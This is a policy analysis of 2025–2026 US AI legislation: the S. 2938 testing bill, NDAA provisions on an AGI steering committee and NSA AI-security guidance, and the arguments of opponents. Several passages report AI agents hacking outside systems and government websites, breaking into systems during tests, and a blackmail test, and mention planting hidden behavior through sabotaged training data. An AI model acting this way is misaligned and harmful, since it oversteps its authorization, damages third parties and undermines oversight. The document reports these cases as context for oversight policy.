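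The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date makes the bill easier to defend as an experiment, but it doesn't apply to the ban, which is in a separate section. Read literally, the bill would still require companies to participate in the program after it had ended. A court would probably treat the duty as over, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

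### Money, secrecy and open models

The bill provides no new money, though it would require the department to recruit or borrow people able to attack the most advanced AI models. The Romney bill authorized $50 million, which Congress would still have had to appropriate. Hawley and Blumenthal invited the department to suggest more funding in its plan, but the plan would draw on the first round of tests, which the department would have to pay for out of its existing budget. If the money ran short, testing might be superficial, or releases might be delayed if the Secretary insisted on testing first.

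The Energy Department is a reasonable choice for the classified work because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, which have secure sites, supercomputers and staff with security clearances. Its expertise in civil liberties and labor markets is less obvious. CAISI already tests models, and a second federal tester could duplicate its work. But companies can decline CAISI's tests, and Congress has never formally authorized the center. The bill could have fixed both problems by giving CAISI the new powers. The sponsors did not explain in their launch statements why they preferred Energy.

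The department also has a conflict of interest. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for faster permits and more energy capacity for data centers, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. A department that helps the AI industry grow might hesitate to obstruct it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split those jobs in 1974. S. 2938 would not make the program independent of the Secretary, whom the president can fire at will. Independent assessments might help, but the bill calls for them only "to the extent feasible".

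Classified testing has drawbacks, even if some secrecy about weapons is unavoidable. Under the bill, companies would receive test reports and Congress would receive an overall plan, but not even a summary would have to be made public. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model might never learn that the model had tested poorly. Classification could also keep results from the people best placed to act on them, because many AI researchers are not US citizens and generally cannot get a security clearance.

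The department could collect the weights of every covered American model, which would make it a very attractive target for foreign spies. The bill contains no security rules for storing the weights and no specific protection for trade secrets. Its defenders could respond that the department already guards nuclear secrets and that the bill lets it request only material "necessary to carry out the program". The department might also be able to test some models on the developers' premises, and the sponsors could easily have added a short clause requiring this where practical.

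The case for checking a model before release is stronger for open models than for those customers can use only through the company's servers, because a developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. But the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model, so a student who adapted one and posted the result online could have the same duties as a large company, with the same minimum fine. The text does not explain how much modification is substantial, and it has no exemption for researchers or small businesses.

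The high threshold limits this burden, because many open models would fall below it. It also weakens the protection, since someone could distill a dangerous model into one that falls below the threshold and release it freely. Enforcement would also be uneven. A foreign developer with no money or staff in the United States could publish its weights and ignore the fine, while an American who built on them would have to comply.

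### Waiting for a vote

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, on the day Hawley introduced it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also welcomed the Romney bill, supported S. 2938. Its president, Brad Carson, said that if Silicon Valley is right about AI surpassing human intelligence, Congress needs to "get serious about federal oversight", FedScoop reported.

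Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the bill's second Republican sponsor on March 19, 2026, according to the index in GovInfo's *BLACKBURN, MARSHA (a Senator from Tennessee)*. She sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs one of its subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her influence might be enough to get the bill considered there, but that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

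Nine months earlier, Blackburn was willing to accept a five-year freeze on state AI laws that did not exempt frontier safety rules. Her support for mandatory testing suggests her interests had broadened, but it does not show that she had come to fear losing control of AI. On the same day, she cosponsored a bill on legal standards for AI products and another requiring reports on AI's effects on jobs. S. 2938 also covers labor markets and civil liberties, so a senator concerned about those issues had enough reason to support it.

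By June 2026, the U.S. Congress record still showed no action on the bill after its referral, and Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored it. Hawley kept pressing for legislation, telling a Raw Story reporter, "There needs to be legislation on this" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026).

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. About a week later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on S. 2938. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, which cites "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems. The senators argued that these incidents removed any doubt about the damage such systems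 could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

A year earlier the sponsors had talked publicly about jobs, civil liberties and national security, but now they led with AI systems going rogue. Romney had shifted the other way in 2024, dropping his reference to humanity by the time he introduced his bill.

The letter is a stronger argument for mandatory testing in general than for every detail of S. 2938. Testing might have warned officials that a model could carry out such attacks, but the bill would not have let them block its release. It also would not have covered hackers' agents built on models below the threshold. The bill would still have produced something useful around that time. If Congress had enacted it on the day Hawley introduced it, the Energy Department's first plan would have been due on September 24, 2026, nine days after Solender reported the letter.

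House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress that week.

In the Senate, S. 2938 also competed with a bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributed the effort largely to a resignation at Anthropic. Stan reported that the draft included the power to block unsafe models, which S. 2938 lacks, and a duty of care for AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take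 reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Cruz and Thune were both working on the rival bill, which was awkward for Hawley and Blumenthal because Cruz controlled the committee that had their bill, S. 2938, and Thune controlled the Senate's schedule. Thune could have brought S. 2938 to the floor without waiting for the committee, but it would still have needed 60 votes.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted upcoming legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability would give companies a financial reason to be careful without a new testing program, but victims could usually sue only after the damage was done. There is no sign that either chamber had voted on S. 2938 by early December 2026. The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it before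 then.

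## What became law: the Pentagon's AGI committee and the NSA's security guidance

While Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was still in committee, two narrower proposals about advanced AI became law as part of the annual defense act (NDAA), which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. One requires the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials to plan for AGI. The other requires the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to write guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign governments. Each resembles an earlier bill that went further in some respects.

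### From an AGI committee to an "AI futures" committee

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had served in Chuck Schumer's AI working group, introduced S. 2604 on July 31, 2025. *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists no other sponsor. The bill would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. It defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from systems built for specific jobs.

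The committee would have analyzed which technologies might lead to AGI, how adversaries were pursuing it and what it could do for the US military. It would also have planned defenses against an adversary's AGI and written a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt its own. That strategy had to include "ethical and policy guardrails" and ways to pay for AGI, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees, which governments use to get something built when private investors find it too risky. Rounds's bill does not contain the word "risk", and he seems to have thought of AGI chiefly as something the Pentagon should be ready to acquire.

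Congress kept his dates and his list of members. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) puts the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-ranking officer, in charge of the committee. Other members include the second-in-command of each military service, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The law reserves no seat for an independent scientist or an AI company, although the Secretary can add representatives of "innovation centers". If these officials agreed on a plan, they would have the authority to carry it out, which most advisory panels lack.

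The committee's duties changed more than its membership. Its first task is now to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or reach AGI. It must forecast how AI models, agents, new chip designs and other technologies could lead to AGI over several time horizons. It must also assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to develop AGI, and how to counter them. It must study how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and the commanders who rely on them. Finally, it must write a strategy for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight". The law drops the purchase commitments and loan guarantees, and requires the strategy only to estimate the money, people and infrastructure needed.

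The most important addition concerns human control. The strategy must include guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". The committee must also assess how AI would affect commanders, including people's ability to override it. If the Air Force adopted a system that assigned hundreds of drones to targets faster than any person could follow, the committee would have to consider how a commander could stop it, but would not have to test whether it would stop.

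This is probably the closest the NDAA comes to addressing loss of control, and it applies only to the Pentagon's own use of AI. It doesn't cover an accident inside a company's laboratory. It also largely leaves out the scenario Jill Tokuda asked about at the June hearing, in which China or Russia loses control of an AI system, because the duties concerning adversaries are about what they develop and use on purpose.

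### The missing definition

The new name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, leaves out AGI, and the law mentions AGI several times without defining it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version of the NDAA defined it in the same words as Rounds's bill. Negotiators removed the definition at some point, but it is unclear why. They may have disagreed about the wording, or wanted a title that sounded less like science fiction.

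The committee now has to decide for itself how to define the AGI it is forecasting. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people at "any task", whereas Rounds had required only "most" tasks. A system that outperformed people at nearly all office work but could not manage a tense negotiation might be AGI by Rounds's definition but not by IBM's. Officials who preferred to report that AGI was far off could choose IBM's stricter definition.

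The change also made the provision easier to overlook. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the committee's work as shaping strategy on "advanced AI", analyzing related technologies and identifying resources. A member of Congress who read only that summary would not learn that the committee's work involves AGI.

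Still, in a rare step, both chambers passed a law that includes a sentence about preparing for AI more advanced than any in existence, and a president who opposed most AI regulation signed it. Congress made AGI less prominent in the law but added most of the law's content on risk.

### A playbook against theft

The NSA provision resembles a bill from members of the House China committee. On June 11, 2025, two weeks before that committee's hearing on AI, Darin LaHood introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, with John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, sponsored a Senate version.

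A trained model's weights are files, so a spy who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The thief can also strip out the developer's safeguards. The bill would have required the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for preventing such theft.

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) limited the playbook to AI that would pose "a grave national security threat" if stolen. Its examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion, research, "model autonomy" or self-improvement. The bill addressed the danger of such systems falling into the wrong hands, but not the risk that people might lose control of a model that can act alone and improve itself.

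The playbook would have identified weak points in data centers and AI companies, the components or insights most useful to a thief, and ways to detect and respond to cyberattacks. It would have covered research ideas as well as files, because a rival who learns how a laboratory trained its best model may not need the weights.

Beyond security advice, the bill would have required the NSA to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. The NSA would also have had to describe what that involvement might look like, including a hypothetical project to build such systems "in a highly secure governmental environment". The description had to cover the protection of weights, security clearances, access controls, defenses against spies and emergency plans.

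The sponsors proposed only to study such a project. They had a practical reason, since a private company can hire guards and lock down its computers but cannot run a counterintelligence service or grant its staff security clearances. If the most capable models needed that much protection, the government would have to provide some of it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, introduced more than three months later, called for options that included nationalization. The House sponsors had reached a related idea because they feared theft, and they did not mention superintelligence.

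They also tried to reassure anyone who saw this as a first step toward regulation. Under one clause, the study of government involvement could not be read as authorizing "any regulatory or enforcement action". The NSA would have had to talk to leading developers, study their safety policies and visit their facilities, but the bill gave it no power to make a company cooperate.

### The guidance that Congress enacted

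Section 6601 of the NDAA gives a smaller job to the same NSA center, which Congress had written into law a year earlier. No official document appears to trace the section to H.R. 3919. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* discusses the next section, also on AI, but not Section 6601. The connection is inferred from similar wording. Both texts use the phrase "technology theft", and both call for the NSA to identify vulnerabilities unique to AI and the elements that would most help an adversary catch up.

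The table compares the bill with U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

| | H.R. 3919 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Theft | Theft or sabotage |
| Adversaries | Foreign states and other well-resourced actors | Foreign states only |
| AI covered | Systems whose theft would pose a grave threat, with examples | "Advanced" AI, with no definition |
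| Government-run AI project | NSA must describe one | Not mentioned |
| Work with developers | NSA must seek them out | NSA may collaborate, if they are willing |
| Deadline | Progress report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
| Publication | Must include a public version | Unclassified or classified, as the NSA chooses |

Unlike H.R. 3919, Section 6601 requires the NSA to plan for sabotage, which is a real improvement. A foreign spy who tampered with an American company's training data might be able to plant hidden behavior of the kind Jack Clark described at the June hearing, without stealing anything.

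Almost everything else in the enacted version is weaker. Section 6601 has no deadline. If the bill's deadlines had run from the day Trump signed the NDAA, the NSA's first report would have been due on March 18, 2026 and the final one on September 14. Section 6601 also lets the NSA decide who sees the guidance. The agency could meet its obligation by giving a classified document to a handful of companies, and neither the public nor most members of Congress would know that it existed.

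The biggest loss is the study of government-run AI. Such a project might be a bad idea, since it would concentrate great power in one place and could slow American developers, but officials who suddenly needed one would be better off with a plan that somebody had already criticized. Section 6601 allows the NSA to write such a plan but gives it no particular reason to do so.

### Testing the military's own models

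A third provision concerns AI that the Pentagon already uses. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to form a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, by June 1, 2026. The team must write a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing models' performance, testing, security and ethical principles, and the Pentagon must use it to assess every "major" AI system by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets other conditions, and systems still in research don't count. A model that helped 40 specialists plan cyberattacks would therefore escape the mandatory assessment, even if its mistakes could be very dangerous. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold raise this problem and add that the timetable is slow, given that companies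 release new frontier models many times a year. Congress also left the standards to the Pentagon, which avoids writing technical rules into a law that would soon be out of date but lets the Pentagon decide how its own systems are judged.

### Why these measures passed

These three provisions give orders to the Pentagon and the NSA but require nothing of AI companies, which can ignore the NSA's advice without penalty. S. 2938 would have imposed duties on companies, backed by large fines. The committee also cost little, because Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. A member who disliked regulation, or who doubted that AGI was coming, had little reason to try to remove it.

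Congress was willing to restrict private companies, though, and even to back rules based on training compute, when the purpose was to hold China back or protect the military. The same NDAA contains the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, including AI. As Kraus explains, the act gives the Treasury a firm legal basis for rules that already forbid some investments in AI systems trained above set computing thresholds and require investors to report others. Another provision, Section 1513, will put security standards for AI into the contracts of companies that supply the Pentagon.

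Competition with China probably explains more. H.R. 3919 came from the members of Congress most concerned with Chinese theft, and two of the steering committee's six duties deal with adversaries. A senator could vote to prepare for AGI because America might build it, because China might, or because it might be impossible to control. The text is easier to pass because it fits all three reasons, but this also makes it weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe.

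The choice of committees helped too. S. 2604 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, where Rounds is a member, and H.R. 3919 to the House Intelligence Committee, where LaHood and Gottheimer sit. Armed Services writes the Senate's version of the NDAA. The intelligence committees write their own annual bill, and U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes the 2025 bill as one of its eight divisions. A sponsor on one of these committees can ask colleagues to add a short provision to a bill they are going to pass anyway. Grassley's whistleblower bill and S. 2938 went to committees with no such annual bill, where a chair could choose not to act on them.

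The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) is dated November 28. House leaders released the combined NDAA text on December 7, and Trump signed it eleven days later. The text is 1,259 pages long, and two of those pages concern AGI. Few members can have read it all in that time, let alone formed a view on the AGI provisions.

Lawmakers have long used the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), to pursue security measures. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to an NDAA. The 2019 NDAA in effect barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. According to Kraus, most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has also happened in the annual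 defense bill.

Congress passes an NDAA every year, so it can build on earlier provisions, as it has with autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons. The 2024 act made the Pentagon brief Congress on any change to the directive, the 2025 act required annual reports on the weapons the Pentagon approved, and Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the rules. Each step was small enough to pass with little opposition. Supporters of H.R. 3919 could try to do the same by adding a deadline to Section 6601 in a later year.

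However, the NDAA's negotiators left out preemption of state AI laws even though Trump supported it, MeriTalk reported. The defense and intelligence committees mostly deal with the government's own use of AI and have no obvious way to require tests of commercial models that the government never buys. The NDAA is therefore poorly suited to enacting the central idea in S. 2938 unless the leaders of other committees agree.

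### What the Pentagon did next

The steering committee had to exist by April 1, 2026, but there is no public record that it did. On March 3, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee's importance to competition with China and asked for a briefing for Senate staff within 60 days. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, examine China's security practices and consider how someone might sabotage a frontier model. He also cited experts who thought AI might soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research (Axios, 2026). Nathaniel Moran had raised the same prospect at the June hearing.

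Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met, and none appears to have emerged by early December. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or publish its minutes. The first document the public is entitled to see is the unclassified part of the report due on January 31, 2027.

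Even if the Pentagon met the April deadline, the committee had only ten months to prepare that report. It could have met just three or four times if it held only the one meeting a quarter that the law requires. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who may produce a report that formally meets Congress's requirements but avoids the difficult disagreements. They see the 11 months between the report and the committee's expiry on December 31, 2027 as a chance to put its findings into practice. The law sets no further tasks for that period, so members of Congress such as Banks would have to keep asking for that work to be done.

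The Pentagon's leaders have shown more interest in speed. Kraus reports that Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. That is close to the opposite of what the committee is supposed to weigh under Section 1535. In June, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 120 days to update the department's buying procedures so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models. The new procedures were due in early October, about eight months before the assessment framework under Section 1533.

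Staffing is another reason for doubt, because writing policies on AGI and testing every major AI system would be hard even for a fully staffed department. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported on a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.

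### What the NSA did next

The NSA was much more visible. In March 2026 it published guidance on AI supply chain risks, including corrupted training data, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The guidance may be part of the agency's response to Section 6601, which asks it to look at supply chains, but it is unclear how much of the NSA's work came from that section.

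A closer match came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation. The agencies said the companies had made millions of requests since late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid their origin, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

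H.R. 3919 had counted the "exploitation of public interfaces" as technology theft, so the advisory addresses one of the dangers the bill's sponsors had in mind. But it is far from a full playbook, because a company that followed all of its advice could still lose its model weights to a hacker or a dishonest employee.

In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend, such as breaking into other systems during a test. Such incidents are very close to loss of control, which Section 6601 does not cover and nothing in the 2025 provisions required the NSA to address. The guidance refers to "super intelligence", and the NSA's center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that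 the federal government has adopted the term to replace "artificial intelligence" in general. The change is odd given that Congress had earlier taken "artificial general intelligence" out of a committee's name.

The NSA also appears to have done far more than give advice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 6, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The article said the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. It had also asked companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results.

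If this is right, fear of theft led the government to restrain developers, though the sponsors of H.R. 3919 had expressly said their study would not authorize such restraint. VandeHei does not link the reviews to Section 6601, which gives the NSA no power to delay or block a model.

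## The opponents and their arguments

President Trump was telling the public that AI needed no new rules, even while the NSA was reportedly slowing some AI models in private. Most of the people with power over AI legislation had leaned toward Trump's public view since early 2025. They rarely had to argue against a particular bill on advanced AI, because it would fail if they ignored it.

### Who could stop a bill

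Ted Cruz had the most direct control over AI bills in the Senate because he chairs the Commerce Committee. About 37% of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress went to that committee, including S. 2938, the testing bill. The next busiest committee received 16%, according to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026). Cruz had already said in May 2025 that the country could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation. He made no known public statement against S. 2938 that year, but as chair he could hold up the bill without one.

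House Republican leaders decided which bills reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson backed the moratorium on state AI laws, but he is not known to have spoken against any of the year's federal safety bills by name.

The White House could threaten a veto, and its views probably discouraged Republicans from signing on. Its AI and crypto "czar", the venture capitalist David Sacks, criticized "AI doomers". When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted a White House warning, not specific to their bill, that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China.

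Business groups mostly asked the administration to loosen existing rules. Kraus reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax a requirement that lenders explain why they rejected an applicant, since some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted the Federal Reserve to exempt generative AI from its 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models. Neither request has much to do with catastrophic risk. Companies may also have lobbied against the safety bills in private.

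The clearest opposition to a named bill came from the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), which criticized S. 2938 within days of its introduction for making developers submit information to the Energy Department for "testing and approval". The word "approval" is misleading, because the bill did not require approval for release.

| Opponent | Power | Public opposition in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | Ran the committee that had S. 2938 | To AI regulation in general |
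| House Republican leaders | Controlled the House schedule | To state AI laws |
| White House | Veto, influence over Republicans | To AI regulation in general |
| Trade associations | Lobbying | To particular existing rules |
| Leading the Future | Election spending | To policies that "stifle innovation" |
| *Reason* | Its readership | To S. 2938 by name |

Nobody appears to have publicly opposed the whistleblower bill.

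### A super PAC with four main donors

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 and announced that it had $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that would slow innovation or help China, along with politicians who supported them. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the group's views would mostly match those of Sacks. Leaders of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded the group, and both companies had supported the moratorium on state AI laws.

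The group's filings show less money than its announcements. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reported. All but about $300,000 came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. By the end of March 2026, the total was $75.5 million, of which the same four had given $75 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group claimed more than $140 million for its whole network that April. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money given to an affiliate, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed explains.

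Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. A group like that can influence even members it never spends money against, because they may fear being its next target. It is impossible to tell whether this kept anyone from cosponsoring S. 2938, because the bill was introduced a month after the newer super PAC was formed and members had other reasons not to support it.

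The AI industry was also divided. A rival network called Public First wanted stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a coauthor of the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

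### Cruz's alternative

On September 10, 2025, nineteen days before Hawley introduced S. 2938, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, S. 2750. It would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that hinder AI products. A "regulatory sandbox" lets a company try something out under supervision without following every rule.

Any person or company under US jurisdiction could apply for a waiver, as long as it had a business based in the United States or planned to set one up within 180 days of signing a waiver agreement. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the bill, lays out the steps. For example, a company that wants to run driverless trucks might need a waiver from the federal rule requiring the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles, because nobody would be aboard to do it. The company would explain to the White House Office of Science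 and Technology Policy why it needs the waiver, what the risks are and how it would reduce them. The office would have 14 days to forward the application to the Transportation Department, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more.

If the department missed its deadline, the White House office could presume the department had no objection. If the department refused, the company could appeal to the same office, whose director would decide within 60 days. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, so the company could go ten years without following the rule. The director could also apply for waivers on the government's own initiative and, if an agency refused, overrule it. The consumer group Public Citizen said the plan "treats Americans as test subjects", according to Claims Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on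 Tech Companies* (2025).

Cruz insisted that a sandbox was "NOT a free pass", and the bill does limit the waivers. As Kraus points out, they cover regulations but not statutes, state laws or most private lawsuits. If Congress had passed both bills, a developer could not have used a waiver to escape the testing duty in S. 2938, because that duty would be in the statute itself. The developer might have been able to escape regulations the Energy Department wrote to fill in the details.

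The SANDBOX Act would have had little effect on the safety of frontier models, because there were almost no binding federal rules on them to waive. It rivaled S. 2938 mainly because both bills needed the same committee's time, and one would waive rules while the other would add them. Cruz's bill is stricter in one respect. A company with a waiver would have to report within 72 hours any incident that harmed consumers, while S. 2938 contains no duty to report incidents.

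### Losing the race with China

Cruz mainly argued that the country leading in AI will shape how the world uses it. On the day he introduced his bill, he told a hearing that if China wins, the result could be "an order built on surveillance and coercion", according to his remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. American rules don't bind Chinese companies, so if the American lead is only a few months, a three-month review could use up most of it. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said in 2026, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China."

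Cruz also pointed to the 1990s, when, he argued, President Bill Clinton left the internet mostly alone while European governments regulated it, and the United States ended up with the big technology companies. Kraus finds this too simple. Clinton's administration also sued Microsoft for abusing its dominance and signed a children's privacy law, and most of Europe's major technology rules came after American companies already led the market. Kraus thinks Cruz has a better point about Europe's patchwork of national rules, which makes it hard for a company to grow across borders. But that point supports a single federal standard, which could still be strict.

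The best reply is that the 2025 bills would have caused very little delay, and the whistleblower bill would have caused none. S. 2938 could have delayed releases if the Energy Department had insisted on testing first, so Cruz's worry is fair there. Some rules help in the race. Kraus gives the example of a bill by Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, to require location tracking in advanced chips so that smugglers cannot easily take them to China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in September 2026 that Congress could set guardrails for the gravest threats "without, in any way, harming our ability to stay ahead", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Winning the race would also not protect the winner if Mark Beall was right about superintelligence.

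### Risks nobody has seen

Sacks told CBS News in September 2026, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Johnson said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. The careful version of this view is that no AI system has caused a catastrophe, forecasts of one depend on chains of assumptions, and regulation has certain costs but uncertain benefits. This was a reasonable position in mid-2025, when the best-known evidence of loss of control was Anthropic's blackmail test, which used a fictional setting.

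But uncertainty about the danger is a better argument against a ban than against testing. S. 2938 would mostly have collected information on whether the danger is real, and someone who thinks it isn't should expect reassuring results.

The evidence also changed. Roll Call reported that by September 2026 AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. These cases show that models can do serious things outside a laboratory that their makers did not intend, which was the part of the warning that had sounded most like science fiction. They do not show that AI will destroy humanity.

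### Existing law and voluntary promises

Cruz said in September 2025, "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." Judges were already applying the law on negligence, contracts and consumer protection to AI. Opponents argued that this gave companies reason to be careful, and that Congress did not need to guess at new rules. A year later Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The largest developers also voluntarily let CAISI test their models.

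Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, partly agreed. He told senators in September 2026 that judge-made law on injuries is flexible enough to handle AI, and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, Roll Call reported. But prosecutors in hacking cases may have to prove intent, a standard written for people, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks in on its own. Ohm wanted Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if the developer was careful.

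Even under strict liability, the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters that the bills were about, because no company could pay for the damage if its model helped someone start an epidemic. Voluntary testing might catch such a model before release, but only if its developer agreed to the test. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether firms heading for the largest stock offerings in history "will voluntarily regulate themselves as opposed to maximize the value of that IPO".

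Sacks argued that executives who said they wanted to slow down do not need Washington's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall. Johnson agreed: "If they want to slow it down, they should." This is true of any one company, but a developer that holds back a model for two months to fix it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the public is hardly safer, because the rival's model has been released. A rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage, at least among American companies.

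### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Sacks's other objection is regulatory capture, which happens when an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. Large AI companies have the lawyers to comply with complicated rules and the access to help write them, while start-ups have neither. The minimum fine in S. 2938 was the same for developers of any size, which gave this argument some support. Critics on the left had similar worries. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

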